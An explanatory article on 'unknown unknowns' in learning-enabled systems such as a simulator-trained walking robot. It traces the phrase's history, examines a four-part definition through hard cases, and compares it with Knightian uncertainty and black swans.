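# Unknown unknowns in learning-enabled systems

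## Learning-enabled systems and where the phrase comes from

In engineering, an *unknown unknown* is a problem that nobody listed in advance. Engineers who put learned components into robots, vehicles and aircraft use the term more narrowly, for events that have almost no data and whose timing and probabilities nobody can predict. These events matter because a learned component's behaviour and most of the evidence for its safety come from data.

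A *learning-enabled system* is a system, often a physical machine, in which at least one component that affects its behaviour was trained on data instead of being programmed by hand. The other components can be conventional. For example, *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (Cai, Mao and colleagues, 2025) joins sensing, navigation and control in one loop for a four-legged robot, with the learning in the control module.

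### A robot that learned to walk in a simulator

One such robot, the four-legged Unitree A1, can illustrate most of the terms. In *Runtime Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained a walking controller for the A1 in PyBullet, a physics simulator, and then ran it on a real A1.

Thirty times a second, the robot's sensors produce a *state*, a list of numbers that describes the robot at that moment. In *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025), the list has ten entries: the height of the centre of mass, three angles (roll, pitch and yaw), three velocities and three rates of rotation. An *action* is the controller's command in response, here six numbers that enter the equations of motion as three linear and three rotational accelerations of the body. A *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action. For the A1, the learned part of the policy is a four-layer neural network whose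 input is the ten differences between the robot's actual state and the commanded one. A linear formula, which the engineers derived from physics, adds a second part to each command.

Cao and colleagues trained the network by deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the learner tries an action, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy to increase its total reward over time. ("Deep" means that the policy is a neural network with several layers.) They built the reward from a single number that measures how far the robot is from its commanded height, speed and posture. If s is the list of deviations and P a table of weights, that number is sᵀPs, and the main part of the reward for one step is sᵀPs before the step minus sᵀPs after it. This part is positive when the step brings the robot closer to its command and negative when it takes the robot further away. A further term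 rewards smooth and economical movement. In the simulator, the command was to walk at 0.6 metres per second with the centre of mass 0.24 metres above the ground. A learner of this kind falls often at first, which is one reason to train it in simulation.

A *model* is a description from which one can calculate what a system will do, or with what probability. The simulator contains one. For the design of the controller Cao and colleagues use a simpler one:

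s(k+1) = A·s(k) + B·a(k) + f(s(k))

Here s(k) is the state at reading k, a(k) is the action, and A and B are tables of numbers that come from physics and can vary with the state. One row, for example, gives the height at the next reading as the present height plus a thirtieth of the present vertical velocity, so a body at 0.24 metres and sinking at 0.3 metres per second should be at 0.23 metres one reading later. If the sensors report 0.22 metres, the extra centimetre is part of f, the *model mismatch*, which is everything in the real motion that A and B leave out.

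Floors differ in how slippery they are, so for two of the policies they tested, Cao and colleagues had the simulator randomly vary the friction, along with the delay between command and movement. This requires a *distribution*, which assigns probabilities to the values a quantity can take. For example, every friction value between two limits might be equally likely. A process is *stationary* if its probabilities do not change over time. The robot's slips on an indoor floor are roughly stationary. Outdoors, rain may freeze, making slips that were rare at noon common by evening. Mao and colleagues simulated a landscape like this for a related robot, the Unitree Go2. Its flat ground gives way to uneven terrain with unexpected patches of ice, and they describe it as non-stationary.

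On the ice, the network may receive combinations of speed, tilt and rotation that rarely occurred in training. An input that differs statistically from the training data is called *out-of-distribution*. The network still returns its six numbers, with no sign that they are a guess.

The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between the simulator and the real machine in its surroundings. Cao and colleagues commanded a real A1 robot to walk at 0.35 metres per second, and set safety limits of 0.3 metres per second either side of the commanded speed and 0.15 metres either side of the commanded height. They ran one simulator-trained policy on the robot unchanged and let another keep learning there. From the first run, which lasted 15 seconds, they concluded that training in the simulator, even with varied friction and delay, could not guarantee the real robot's safety. They blame the sim-to-real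 gap and unknown unknowns together. A single short run cannot separate the two, and the lower commanded speed, which the experimenters chose, may also have contributed. The simulator evidently left out something that mattered, but this run is not enough to identify it.

People who build such machines know this worry. Georgia Tech (2026) reported on a new way of training a humanoid robot to walk. A member of the team recalled doubting that a policy suited to flat ground would also handle rough terrain in the real world, even though it had performed passably in simulation.

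### Why safety arguments lean on past data

Safety engineers think of safety in terms of risk, which depends on how often harm occurs and how bad it is. They estimate how often it occurs largely from records and tests. Commercial aviation has achieved a very low risk. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites a fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

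In many industries, developers gather evidence into a *safety case*, a documented argument that the safeguards will keep the system safe in its expected environments. The National Academies point out that this approach succeeds only if the system runs in environments similar to those its designers considered.

Suppose that the A1 falls in 1 of 1,000 runs on a dry floor and in 1 of 2 runs on ice (the figures are invented). A team that tests only on dry floors will measure a fall rate of about 0.001. If 2 per cent of runs in actual use take place on ice, the true rate is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.5, or about 0.011, eleven times what the team measured. Another ten thousand runs on dry floors would make the measured rate more precise but no closer to the true one. The team can correct the estimate by testing on ice and finding out how often ice occurs, but only if somebody has thought of ice as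 a possible condition.

Learned components make it harder to check whether test conditions resemble those in use. The National Academies warn that a learned model cannot be trusted on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, but concede that this coverage is hard to define. A camera image contains so many numbers that every image lies far from every other. Many projects also train on data collected for a different purpose, so no one ever specified what the data should cover. Mathematical bounds on a network's errors on new inputs rest on assumptions that fail in practice. The A1's ten-number state is an easier case, but those numbers describe the robot's own body and give little information about the ground a metre ahead.

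An error rate of 5 per cent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, whereas established safety engineering methods can bring the failure rates of critical subsystems below one in a billion. The National Academies consider it essentially impossible to close that gap through statistical learning alone.

All this would matter less if learned components stayed in *closed worlds*, environments that engineers have fully mapped and modelled. But a main reason for using machine learning in such systems is that it lets them work in *open worlds*, where the obstacles, the road conditions and the behaviour of other vehicles may all be new. That novelty also weakens the argument that the systems are safe.

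### The phrase before and after 2002

By the end of the 1960s, the American aerospace industry used "unknown unknowns", meaning problems that nobody had thought of, often enough to shorten it to "unk-unks". *Fortune* used the short form in a headline about Lockheed in August 1969. An article in the *Armed Forces Journal* of December 1968 had both "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" in its title. Lieutenant General William B. Bunker had observed that developing complex weapons brings technical problems of both kinds. Also in 1968, Hudson Drake of North American Rockwell, a large contractor, argued in an industry study that firms like his had to solve both known unknowns and "unanticipated unknowns".

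The OSD Historical Office, which publishes the official history of the US Secretary of Defense's office, used "unanticipated unknowns" in the title of its chapter on how the Pentagon managed innovation in the 1960s. The chapter suggests what kinds of surprises people had in mind. Convair was already tooling up to mass-produce its F-102 interceptor when it became clear that the wing's drag kept the aircraft below the speed of sound. The redesign forced the company to discard 20,000 of its 30,000 tools. In 1963, RAND, a research institute, found that four of the Air Force's six most recent fighters had ended up with different engines from those planned.

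The cost estimate for another project, the Mark II avionics system, grew from $425 million in June 1966 to $1.09 billion in January 1968. The OSD Historical Office blames the increase only partly on unanticipated unknowns, because the government and the contractors also made avoidable mistakes. A division of North American Rockwell, Drake's employer, built the Mark II. A contractor over budget has an interest in calling a problem unforeseeable, and so does anyone whose robot has failed.

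By 1979 the term had a rough definition. E. D'Appolonia, a consulting engineer, told a Canadian royal commission on uranium mining that known unknowns are conditions one can anticipate but cannot quantify from past experience, whereas unknown unknowns are phenomena that neither experience nor theory gives any reason to expect. This is close to what roboticists mean by the terms. It also resembles the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which has calculable odds, and uncertainty, which has none.

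Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a press briefing on 12 February 2002. According to CNN's live transcript (2002), a reporter asked whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried or was willing to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, given reports that there was no evidence of a direct link. Rumsfeld replied that there are known knowns, which we know we know; known unknowns, which we know we do not know; and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know". He said that the last category tends to be the difficult one.

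In the exchange that followed, a reporter asked whether the matter at hand was an unknown unknown, and Rumsfeld would not say. By his own definition it could not have been one, because everyone in the room could state the question of whether Iraq was supplying such weapons, even if nobody there could answer it. Another reporter soon objected that the original question was about evidence, not anything unknowable. Examples of unknown unknowns are awkward to give because naming a possibility takes it out of Rumsfeld's third category.

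In his 2011 memoir, Rumsfeld wrote that he first heard a variant of the phrase from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when the two served on a commission on missile threats in the late 1990s. The phrase therefore seems to have reached the Pentagon from aerospace, and some machine-learning researchers then took it from Rumsfeld. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on learning systems, cites his speech to argue that machine learning can deal with known unknowns, while those who defend it against attackers often face unknown unknowns. Surprises in that field come from an opponent who looks for them, unlike those caused by natural hazards such as ice.

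Rumsfeld's categories also resemble an older scheme from psychology, the Johari window, which Joseph Luft and Harry Ingham developed in 1955 to help people understand how they deal with others. EBSCO's *Johari Window* describes its four boxes: what a person and others both know about that person, what the person knows but keeps hidden, what others know but the person does not see, and what nobody knows. But Luft and Ingham compared what two parties know, whereas Rumsfeld's scheme sorts things by whether a single party knows them and whether it is aware of knowing or not knowing them.

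Rumsfeld had named three of the four combinations of known and unknown. The fourth is the *unknown known*, and people disagree about what it means. In 2004 the philosopher Slavoj Žižek used it for beliefs that people hold but disown. Rumsfeld gave two definitions in Errol Morris's film *The Unknown Known* (2013). He first defined unknown knowns as things you think you know but turn out not to, and later as things you know without knowing that you do. Amanda Simpson's definition is the most useful for engineers. Simpson, a former head of research and technology at Airbus Americas, uses the term in a column for Aerospace America for knowledge and assumptions that exist somewhere in an organisation but that its people do not consciously recognise. Her examples include the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 despite concerns about the cold that morning, and the Mars Climate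 Orbiter, which failed in 1999 over a unit conversion because everyone assumed that all the teams were using the same units.

Neither loss came from a lack of information, and the same could be true of a fall by the A1. A motor supplier might have logged a certain fault for years without the engineers who trained the walking policy ever hearing of it. The fault would be a complete surprise to those engineers, even though there is plenty of data on it. Rumsfeld never said who "we" are, so his wording does not settle whether such a fault is an unknown unknown.

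## The definition and its four conditions

Roboticists have since given the phrase a more exact meaning than Rumsfeld did. In *Runtime Learning Machine*, Cao and colleagues use it for any event or circumstance, or the result of one, that is "not known in advance and cannot be predicted in time and distributions". They then explain why such things make safety hard to guarantee, and mention that there is almost no historical data on them. Together, the two statements contain four conditions:

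- *Novelty*: nobody knew of the event in advance.
- *Data*: there are almost no records of it.
- *Timing*: nobody can predict when it will happen.
- *Distribution*: nobody can predict how probable its various forms and sizes are.

Cao and colleagues infer from the last three conditions that no model of such events is available. Their wording leaves some doubt about whether the data condition is part of the definition or only describes what unknown unknowns are usually like. The timing condition also suits events better than circumstances. A screw in the robot's leg that has been loose since it left the factory is a circumstance, and it makes little sense to ask when it will happen.

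*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, September 2024) gave almost the same definition before *Runtime Learning Machine* did in March 2025. Later in 2025, Mao and colleagues loosened the definition in *Real-DRL*, which describes unknown unknowns as hard to simulate and predict, and often lacking enough historical data for scientific modelling. The new wording replaces "cannot" with "hard to" and "almost zero" with "often not enough", and drops the phrase "not known in advance".

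The looser wording covers many more cases. It includes gusts between tall buildings, for example, because they are hard to simulate and predict, and a delivery drone maker may have few measurements of them. But every drone engineer knows about gusts, so the novelty condition in the earlier wording excludes them. The four conditions are therefore the better starting point.

### The three categories in the equation of motion

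Cao and colleagues contrast unknown unknowns with known knowns, such as Newton's laws of motion, and with known unknowns, such as Gaussian noise whose mean and variance nobody has measured. All three, they write, jointly govern how a machine like the A1 moves. Its equation of motion, in simplified form, shows how they differ:

s(k+1) = A·s(k) + B·a(k) + f(s(k))

The tables A and B come from Newton's laws, so they are known knowns. In the 2024 paper, Cao and colleagues label A and B "known" and the model mismatch f "unknown". Their "unknown" is not equivalent to "unknown unknown", because f also contains things that people know well, and some unknown unknowns arise outside it.

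The term f can include well-known effects, such as gravity. Between readings, gravity changes a falling body's vertical velocity by about 0.33 metres per second, regardless of the robot's state or the command. The equations that Cao and colleagues use for the A1 therefore have a separate term for gravity, outside A and B. In the general formula, that term can only go in f.

Known unknowns are also in f. Suppose that a slightly rough floor gives the robot small random jolts that follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The mean, which is the average jolt, and the variance, which measures the spread, completely determine the curve. The engineers know neither number, but they know exactly what to measure. At thirty readings a second, half a minute of walking gives them 900 readings. If the jolts are independent, that is enough to estimate the mean to within about a thirtieth of the standard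 deviation (the square root of the variance), and more walking improves the estimate.

A sheet of ice that nobody thought of would also add to f, but the engineers would have no curve to fit for it. The robot's computer receives only the total. If the body is a centimetre lower than A and B predict, the difference could come from ordinary roughness, ice or both, and a single reading of f cannot separate them. The three categories describe what people knew about a cause beforehand, so causes from different categories can have the same effect on the robot.

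Cao and colleagues name two sources of unknown unknowns: unforeseen operating environments and the neural network itself, which has a huge number of parameters and is hard to analyse mathematically. The network's output is part of the action a(k), which the robot's computer records exactly. If the network issues a bizarre command, the robot can therefore lurch just as A and B predict, with nothing unusual in f.

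### Where the definition comes from

Cao and colleagues cite Bartz-Beielstein's *Why we need an AI-resilient society* (2019) for their definition, though it is about the dangers of AI for society, not about robots. Bartz-Beielstein describes unknown unknowns as threats that we will never know in advance. His example is radioactivity before Henri Becquerel discovered it in 1896. Until then, people who worked with uranium could not protect themselves from its radiation because they did not know it existed.

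This matches the novelty condition, but not the timing condition. Bartz-Beielstein classes threats whose timing is unknown as *known* unknowns, because people know that they will come but not when. Cao and colleagues treat unpredictable timing as a characteristic of unknown unknowns. The two accounts are compatible if an unknown unknown must meet all four conditions. But then unpredictable timing cannot distinguish unknown unknowns from known unknowns, since known unknowns can have it too.

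The two accounts also differ over the word "never". If an unknown unknown is something we will never know in advance, looking for unknown unknowns before an accident is futile by definition. Cao and colleagues write only "not known in advance", which leaves open the possibility that more effort would have uncovered the event. Their version is more useful to engineers, who can decide how much effort to make.

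In April 2026 Bartz-Beielstein published a revised and extended version under the same title, so anyone checking the citation needs to look for the 2019 text. The new abstract covers large language models, nine features of AI (including hallucination and sycophancy) and a three-part plan for resilience, but does not mention unknown unknowns.

### Hard cases

The cases below meet some of the definition's four conditions and fail others. They help show whether all four are necessary and whether any of them would be enough alone.

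| Case | Known in advance? | Data? | Timing predictable? | Distribution predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay of one radioactive atom | Yes | Plenty | No | Yes, precisely |
| Strong earthquake in a given region | Yes | Plenty | No | Roughly, over decades |
| Freezing rain under a robot | Yes, by people | Plenty on rain, little on the robot | Often, hours ahead | Partly |
| Radioactivity, before 1896 | No | Some, but nobody understood it | No | No |
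| A trained network's bad commands | Possible in general, not one by one | As much as engineers generate | Only if the inputs are | Only if that of the inputs is |
| San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | Elements yes, scale apparently not | Plenty on small failures | No | Not at that scale |

Unpredictable timing alone does not make an event an unknown unknown. Half of any quantity of carbon-14 decays in about 5,730 years, so each atom, whatever its age, has about a 1 in 8,300 chance of decaying in the next year. Nobody can predict when a particular atom will decay, but physicists know the distribution of decay times very well.

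A lack of data is not enough to make an event an unknown unknown either. Nobody has ever recorded the impact of an asteroid ten kilometres across, but astronomers know that such impacts are possible. Once they have measured an asteroid's orbit, they can often use the law of gravity to calculate decades ahead whether it will hit the Earth.

The distribution condition needs a subtler example. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone drawing a ball doesn't know the probability of red, but does know that the ball will be red or black. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) discusses how economists handle such cases. Some replace the single unknown probability with a set of candidates, such as every value between 20 and 80 per cent. This still assumes a complete list of what could happen. If a wasp flies out of the urn, neither a single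 probability nor a set of probabilities for red and black would have covered it. The paper argues that a surprise cannot be among the events a decision maker already lists as possible.

If an event is on nobody's list, nobody can have given it a date or a probability, so an event that meets the novelty condition also meets the timing and distribution conditions. (Someone may have set aside 1 per cent for "anything else", but that doesn't give a probability for wasps in particular.) The reverse does not hold, since an event can have an unknown date and an unknown probability and still be on everyone's list.

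To separate unknown unknowns from ordinary chance, "not known in advance" has to mean that nobody knew such a thing *could* happen. If it meant only that nobody knew the event *would* happen that day, every earthquake and every decaying atom would meet the condition.

The data condition, by contrast, does not follow from novelty. In the late 1850s the French photographer Abel Niépce de Saint-Victor reported that uranium salts darkened photographic plates even in the dark. Data on radioactivity therefore existed some four decades before its discovery, but nobody recognised them as such. The motor fault in the supplier's log is a similar case. If the data condition applies strictly, neither is an unknown unknown, and the motor fault is an unknown known in Amanda Simpson's sense. The condition is useful in practice because a company can prevent surprises like the motor fault by asking its suppliers.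 But excluding radioactivity would be odd, since it is the example in the source that Cao and colleagues cite. It is more sensible to count only data that somebody at the time could have recognised as relevant.

"Cannot be predicted" also needs a precise meaning, and the reasonable one is that nobody could have predicted the event with the knowledge and methods available before it happened. *Prediction in Cyber Security* (2018), which covers malware analysis, separates three kinds of unknown: what analysts could find out but have not yet, what is knowable in theory but not in practice, and what is inherently unknowable. If "cannot" meant inherently unpredictable, hardly anything would meet both the timing and distribution conditions. For example, the moment of an atom's decay is inherently unknowable, as far as physicists can tell, but its distribution is precisely known. If "cannot" meant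 only "has not yet", the definition would include events that someone failed to foresee only because they did not read an available forecast.

#### Earthquakes, ice and blackouts

In an appendix, Cao and colleagues mention earthquakes and volcanic eruptions as "unbounded unknowns", disturbances with no fixed limit on their size, for which they think there is generally no probabilistic solution. They do not say outright that an earthquake is an unknown unknown, and by their own conditions it is not one. Seismologists have detailed records, which show that in a given region earthquakes one step higher on the magnitude scale are roughly ten times rarer. Engineers use such figures to design buildings. An earthquake may be too strong for a robot to withstand without being unknown.

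Freezing rain is harder to classify. Mao and colleagues give it as an example of an environment that can bring a new type of unknown unknown. However, meteorologists forecast freezing rain, and people have long known that ice is slippery, though nobody had data on how this robot, with this policy, would move over uneven, icy ground.

Whether an event is new depends on how finely one describes it. Every step a robot takes is new if described to the last decimal place, while no accident is new if described only as "the robot falls over", because every engineer already anticipates falls. A workable rule is to use the broadest description that would have led the engineers to do something differently. "Ice" fits this rule because thinking of it would have led them to train the policy on very slippery ground. "The robot falls over" is too broad, because they were already trying to prevent that.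 Under this rule, ice was an unknown unknown only if nobody on the team had thought of it.

In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco stalled Waymo driverless cars. It was already familiar that power cuts darken traffic lights and that a driverless car could stop at a dark light. The surprise was the scale, with many cars meeting many dark lights at once.

*Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) distinguishes qualitative from quantitative unknown unknowns. A qualitative unknown unknown is a new phenomenon, like radioactivity. A quantitative one is a familiar quantity with a value outside the range that people believed possible. For example, the paper discusses the energy that a laser must deliver to ignite a fusion reaction. Physicists have a range in mind, but it is possible, though unlikely, that the true value is outside it. The value could be below the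 range if an unidentified manufacturing fault has spoiled their experiments, or above it if they misinterpreted the experiments that gave them the upper limit.

The power cut looks like a quantitative surprise. The description "the whole fleet meets dark traffic lights at once" could also have led engineers to prepare differently, for example by testing what happens when many cars need help together. Someone at the company may still have considered this event. A company can foresee an event, judge it too unlikely to justify the expense of preparing, and then be caught out when it happens. An observer on the street could not distinguish this from a failure to foresee the event.

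#### A network that anyone can read

The neural network is an odd case because nothing in it is hidden. The A1's policy network, with inner layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, has about 44,000 adjustable numbers. Anyone with the file can read them all and calculate the network's response to any state. Its output is also bounded, because the final layer limits each value to between −1 and 1 before the software scales it to a command.

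People lack an overview of the network's behavior. If engineers divided each of the ten inputs into only 100 steps, there would be 10²⁰ combinations to check, which would take more than 3,000 years at a billion checks per second. One of those combinations may be a state in which the robot is upright and safe but the network commands a violent twist.

Even so, the network alone does not fit the definition well. Engineers can generate as much data on it as they like, and if they know how often each state occurs, they can sample states and estimate how often bad commands will follow. The network becomes a source of unknown unknowns when an unforeseen environment produces states nobody thought to sample. Cao and colleagues list the environment and the network as separate examples, but the network's unknown unknowns depend largely on the environment's.

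### Giving examples of the unforeseen

*Mining for Unknown Unknowns* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 2023) defines unknown unknowns as relevant future contingencies that nobody has described beforehand. On that definition, as on Rumsfeld's, nobody can give an example that still lies ahead. Past examples are also open to dispute. The paper cites the Covid-19 pandemic as a reminder of how full life is of unknown unknowns, although epidemiologists had warned for years about a pandemic of a new respiratory virus and many governments had plans for one.

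A similar difficulty affects attempts to test for unknown unknowns. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) defines them as entirely unforeseen behaviours for which no prior data exist. This definition includes the novelty and data conditions but not the other two. The paper classifies 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of tests for AI systems) by the kind of risk they address, with 170 for known knowns, 33 for known unknowns, 5 for unknown knowns and 2 for unknown unknowns. Even two is puzzling, because whoever writes a test must have some idea of what it should detect. At most, a benchmark can create conditions in which unforeseen behaviour may appear.

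People are not very good at imagining unexpected events. In *The Expected Unexpected & Unexpected Unexpected*, Quinn, Campbell and Keane (2019) gave people everyday scenarios and asked them to think of something unexpected that might happen. The answers tended to stay close to the details of the scenario and to involve familiar ways in which plans fail. Inventive answers, which introduced new objects or actions, were less typical. The order of the sentences in the scenario also weakly influenced which objects people mentioned. The experiments did not involve engineers or robots, but a team listing possible surprises for a walking robot may well come up mostly with familiar problems, such as slippery floors and flat batteries.

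Yet the puzzle about examples does not make the concept empty. A writer can be confident that a long book contains a misprint without being able to point to one. Similarly, a team can have good reason to think that its list of hazards is incomplete, especially if earlier lists were. Past examples are also legitimate if they come with a date. Radioactivity was an unknown unknown in 1895, and describing it now does not change what people knew then.

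A writer can also name a source of surprises without naming the surprises themselves. "Unforeseen operating environments" and the network's parameter space are both sources in this sense. Freezing rain is instead a particular hazard, which Cao, Mao and their colleagues evidently had in mind when they wrote about it. It is therefore an example of an unknown unknown only if it was unknown to someone or something else.

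### Unknown to whom?

In *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Madala and Do use the example of a car that can drive anywhere without human help. They consider what is unknown to the learned models in the car, to the car as a whole, and to the engineers and analysts who build and check it. For each of these parties, they divide all possible knowledge into K, which the party has, and N, which it lacks. Known unknowns and unknown unknowns both belong to N, but the party has identified only the known unknowns as things it does not know about.

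The same thing can fall into different categories for different parties. If a model's training data contain only traffic signs, pedestrians are unknown to that model, but not necessarily to the car, which may have a second model for detecting people. Madala and Do also imagine a car whose engineers left snow out of its training because snow rarely falls in the region. When it does snow, they call the snow an unknown unknown for the car. The engineers knew about snow, since they had judged it unlikely. Madala and Do's example of an unknown unknown for the engineers is a pedestrian in a reflective costume, a case that none of them had considered and that leads to a collision.

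A car can safely handle a hazard that its engineers did not know about. Learned models often give correct outputs for inputs unlike any in their training data, so another car might brake for the costume without anyone having planned for it. Madala and Do make this point, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that road conditions unknown to the engineers always remain unknown unknowns for the car and its models.

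These categories are also difficult to apply to machines. A network is not aware of anything, so it cannot be aware of what it lacks. Madala and Do's example of a known unknown is a monitor that detects when a model is uncertain about its input. For a machine, an unfamiliar input would then be a known unknown if it triggers the monitor and an unknown unknown if it does not. But engineers can make the monitor more sensitive, which would turn some unknown unknowns into known unknowns without anybody learning anything new about roads or pedestrians.

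Cao and colleagues use more than one standard for what counts as an unknown unknown in their experiments on the A1 robot. They count kicks, sideways pushes and weights dropped on the robot's back because none of these had occurred in the learned controller's training, although the experimenters arranged them. They also count a computer fault on the robot, which they describe as unknown "to us", meaning to the experimenters.

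Both standards are useful. The training data affects how the robot reacts when kicked, while the engineers' knowledge affects everything they could have done beforehand, from choosing sensors to keeping the robot inside in winter. The novelty condition makes most sense when applied to the engineers, because a network never knows of anything in advance, and "out-of-distribution" already describes inputs unlike its training data. By the engineers' standard, neither the kicks nor the freezing rain in the simulated landscape is an unknown unknown.

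But the engineers' actual knowledge is a poor standard for judging them, because a team that never reads accident reports would have more unknown unknowns than a careful one, and therefore more excuses. A fairer standard is what a competent team could have found out at the time. Product liability law in most EU countries works this way. A producer can escape liability by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. By that standard, the motor supplier's log would count against the engineers who never asked for it.

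### After the first occurrence

Once engineers have investigated the collision with the reflective costume, it no longer meets the novelty condition for them. Madala and Do expect most unknown unknowns to become known unknowns when discovered, and a few to become known knowns if the engineers have enough expertise or get help from others who do.

The other conditions change much less. Suppose a fault has occurred once in 1,000 runs and operating conditions stay the same. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.025 to about 5.6 faults per 1,000 runs, so the upper limit is more than 200 times the lower. Nobody can say when the fault will recur or whether the next occurrence will be worse. The fault is now a known unknown in the sense that it has a name, but the engineers know far less about it than about Gaussian noise, for which they lack only the mean and variance.

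Radioactivity was an unknown unknown in 1895, but the distribution of its decay times is now known precisely. Within about seven years of Becquerel's discovery in 1896, Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy had found that radioactive substances decay exponentially, which is the law behind the figures for carbon-14. An explanation that applied to every sample made the difference. Engineers might do something similar on a small scale for reflective costumes if they can work out from optics which materials will confuse their sensors.

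An event can happen and still be an unknown unknown if nobody recognises it as something new, as the plates that darkened in the 1850s show. When a robot falls on ice, an engineer who reads the log may blame a worn foot, and the ice will be just as much of a surprise next time.

Even a correct diagnosis doesn't change the learned component until somebody retrains it or it learns from the event itself. The A1's controller can keep learning while the robot walks. It stores each reading, with the action taken and the result, in a memory called a replay buffer, and trains on random samples from it. Cao and colleagues used samples of 512 entries for the A1. If the buffer holds 100,000 entries (an invented figure) and the slip on the ice lasted ten readings, only about one sample in twenty will include any part of the slip. Mao and colleagues describe this as an imbalance of experience, because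 the controller gets the least practice from rare and dangerous moments. A second robot of the same type has its own buffer, so it gets no practice from the slip.

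## Other meanings of the term and related notions

Novelty, data, timing and distribution together fix one meaning of "unknown unknown". Many machine-learning researchers use the phrase for certain mistakes of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into classes. Some computer scientists use it for events that their software cannot handle. Economists, risk analysts and safety engineers have related terms that people often treat as synonyms. Four invented cases involving a small delivery robot help to tell these notions apart:

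- *The white dog.* The robot's image classifier learned from photographs of black dogs and white cats. It labels a white dog as a cat, with a confidence of 99 per cent. The engineers know that white dogs exist but never noticed that the photographs had none.
- *The worn actuator.* A motor in the robot's leg has lost some of its strength. The controller makes up for this with slightly larger commands, so every sensor reading stays within its usual range. The engineers know how long such motors last and wrote a routine that reacts to abnormal readings.
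- *The new object.* A kind of object that nobody has ever seen or imagined lies in the robot's path.
- *The vandals.* People push the robot into traffic. The engineers had thought of this but had no figures, because the town had never had such a robot. They judged it too unlikely to be worth writing software for.

### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) calls a situation *risk* when people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics. He calls it *uncertainty* when they do not, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others. Champagne makers face risk because they cannot tell which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share do, so the loss is an ordinary cost. An operator with thousands of robots can budget for worn motors in the same way.

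A manufacturer considering enlarging a factory faces uncertainty because too few past decisions are similar enough to give a probability. The manufacturer will still estimate how the extension will turn out and how likely that estimate is to be right. Knight considers it misleading to treat that likelihood as an objective probability.

This kind of uncertainty meets the distribution condition but not the novelty condition. The manufacturer knows what could go wrong, such as customers buying less than expected, just as the robot's engineers knew about vandals. Knight did also recognise surprises like the new object. After listing five ways in which people differ when they face uncertainty, he added a possible sixth factor: events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement.

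Analysts can still assign a probability to an event that is uncertain in Knight's sense. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), a guide for the offshore industry, gives the example of a platform that has had many small leaks but no large one. Past records suggest 2 large leaks per 100 platform-years, and an analyst might settle on 5 per 100 for this platform, a figure that expresses a degree of belief based on what the analyst knows. The guide warns that the same probability can be based on very different amounts of knowledge. Someone might give a probability of 0.5 both to heads in a coin toss and to a terrorist attack, but have good grounds only for the coin. The robot's engineers could make a weak estimate of this kind for vandals, but not for the new object, which nobody had listed.

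In engineering, "risk" has a wider meaning than Knight's. The international standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) interprets this to mean that a risk concerns a known event whose occurrence, consequences or both are uncertain. A safety engineer would therefore call the vandals a risk, while an economist would call them an uncertainty. The white paper treats unknown unknowns as a separate category.

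### Black swans

The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularized the term "black swan" for shocks that nobody expected. His definition, which MacTutor's *Prologue to The Black Swan* reproduces, has three parts. The event lies outside regular expectations because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, it has an extreme impact, and people afterwards come up with explanations that make it look predictable.

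Of Taleb's requirements for a black swan, only the one that nothing in the past points to the event resembles the four conditions. If the robot walks around the new object, the object is an unknown unknown but not a black swan. Whether an event is a black swan also depends on whether people explain it away afterwards, so nobody can confirm one on the day it happens. Taleb chose the extra requirements because he is concerned with how exceptional events affect predictability and how to withstand the harmful ones. On his website, Fooled by Randomness, he separates this subject from the old logical puzzle of whether an exception to a rule is possible.

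Whether an event is a black swan also depends on the observer. ACT Wiki's *Black swan* retells Taleb's story of a turkey that people feed for 1,000 days and slaughter just before Christmas. The slaughter is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher.

Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, calls any extreme event a black swan if it is surprising relative to someone's knowledge or beliefs. This covers unknown unknowns, but also events that other people knew about, as the butcher did, and events that people judged so improbable that they did not believe they would occur. If the crash is severe enough, the vandalism counts as a black swan because the engineers dismissed it. If they had taken the scattered signs of vandalism seriously, it would instead have been what Flage and Aven (2015) call an emerging risk: knowledge is weak,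 but there are grounds to believe that a new type of event could occur. They match emerging risks to known unknowns.

Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, want to restrict "black swan" to unknown unknowns because they think the wider definition leads to bad risk management. Barth and Schreft (2025), in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, also use the narrow definition. They conclude that nobody can prevent new black swans, so policymakers should make the financial system resilient to crises they cannot foresee. That conclusion would be wrong for Aven's wider category, because the engineers could have prevented a surprise that other people knew about by asking those people, and could have prepared for the vandals. The advantage of the narrow definition is therefore that everything under it calls for the same response.

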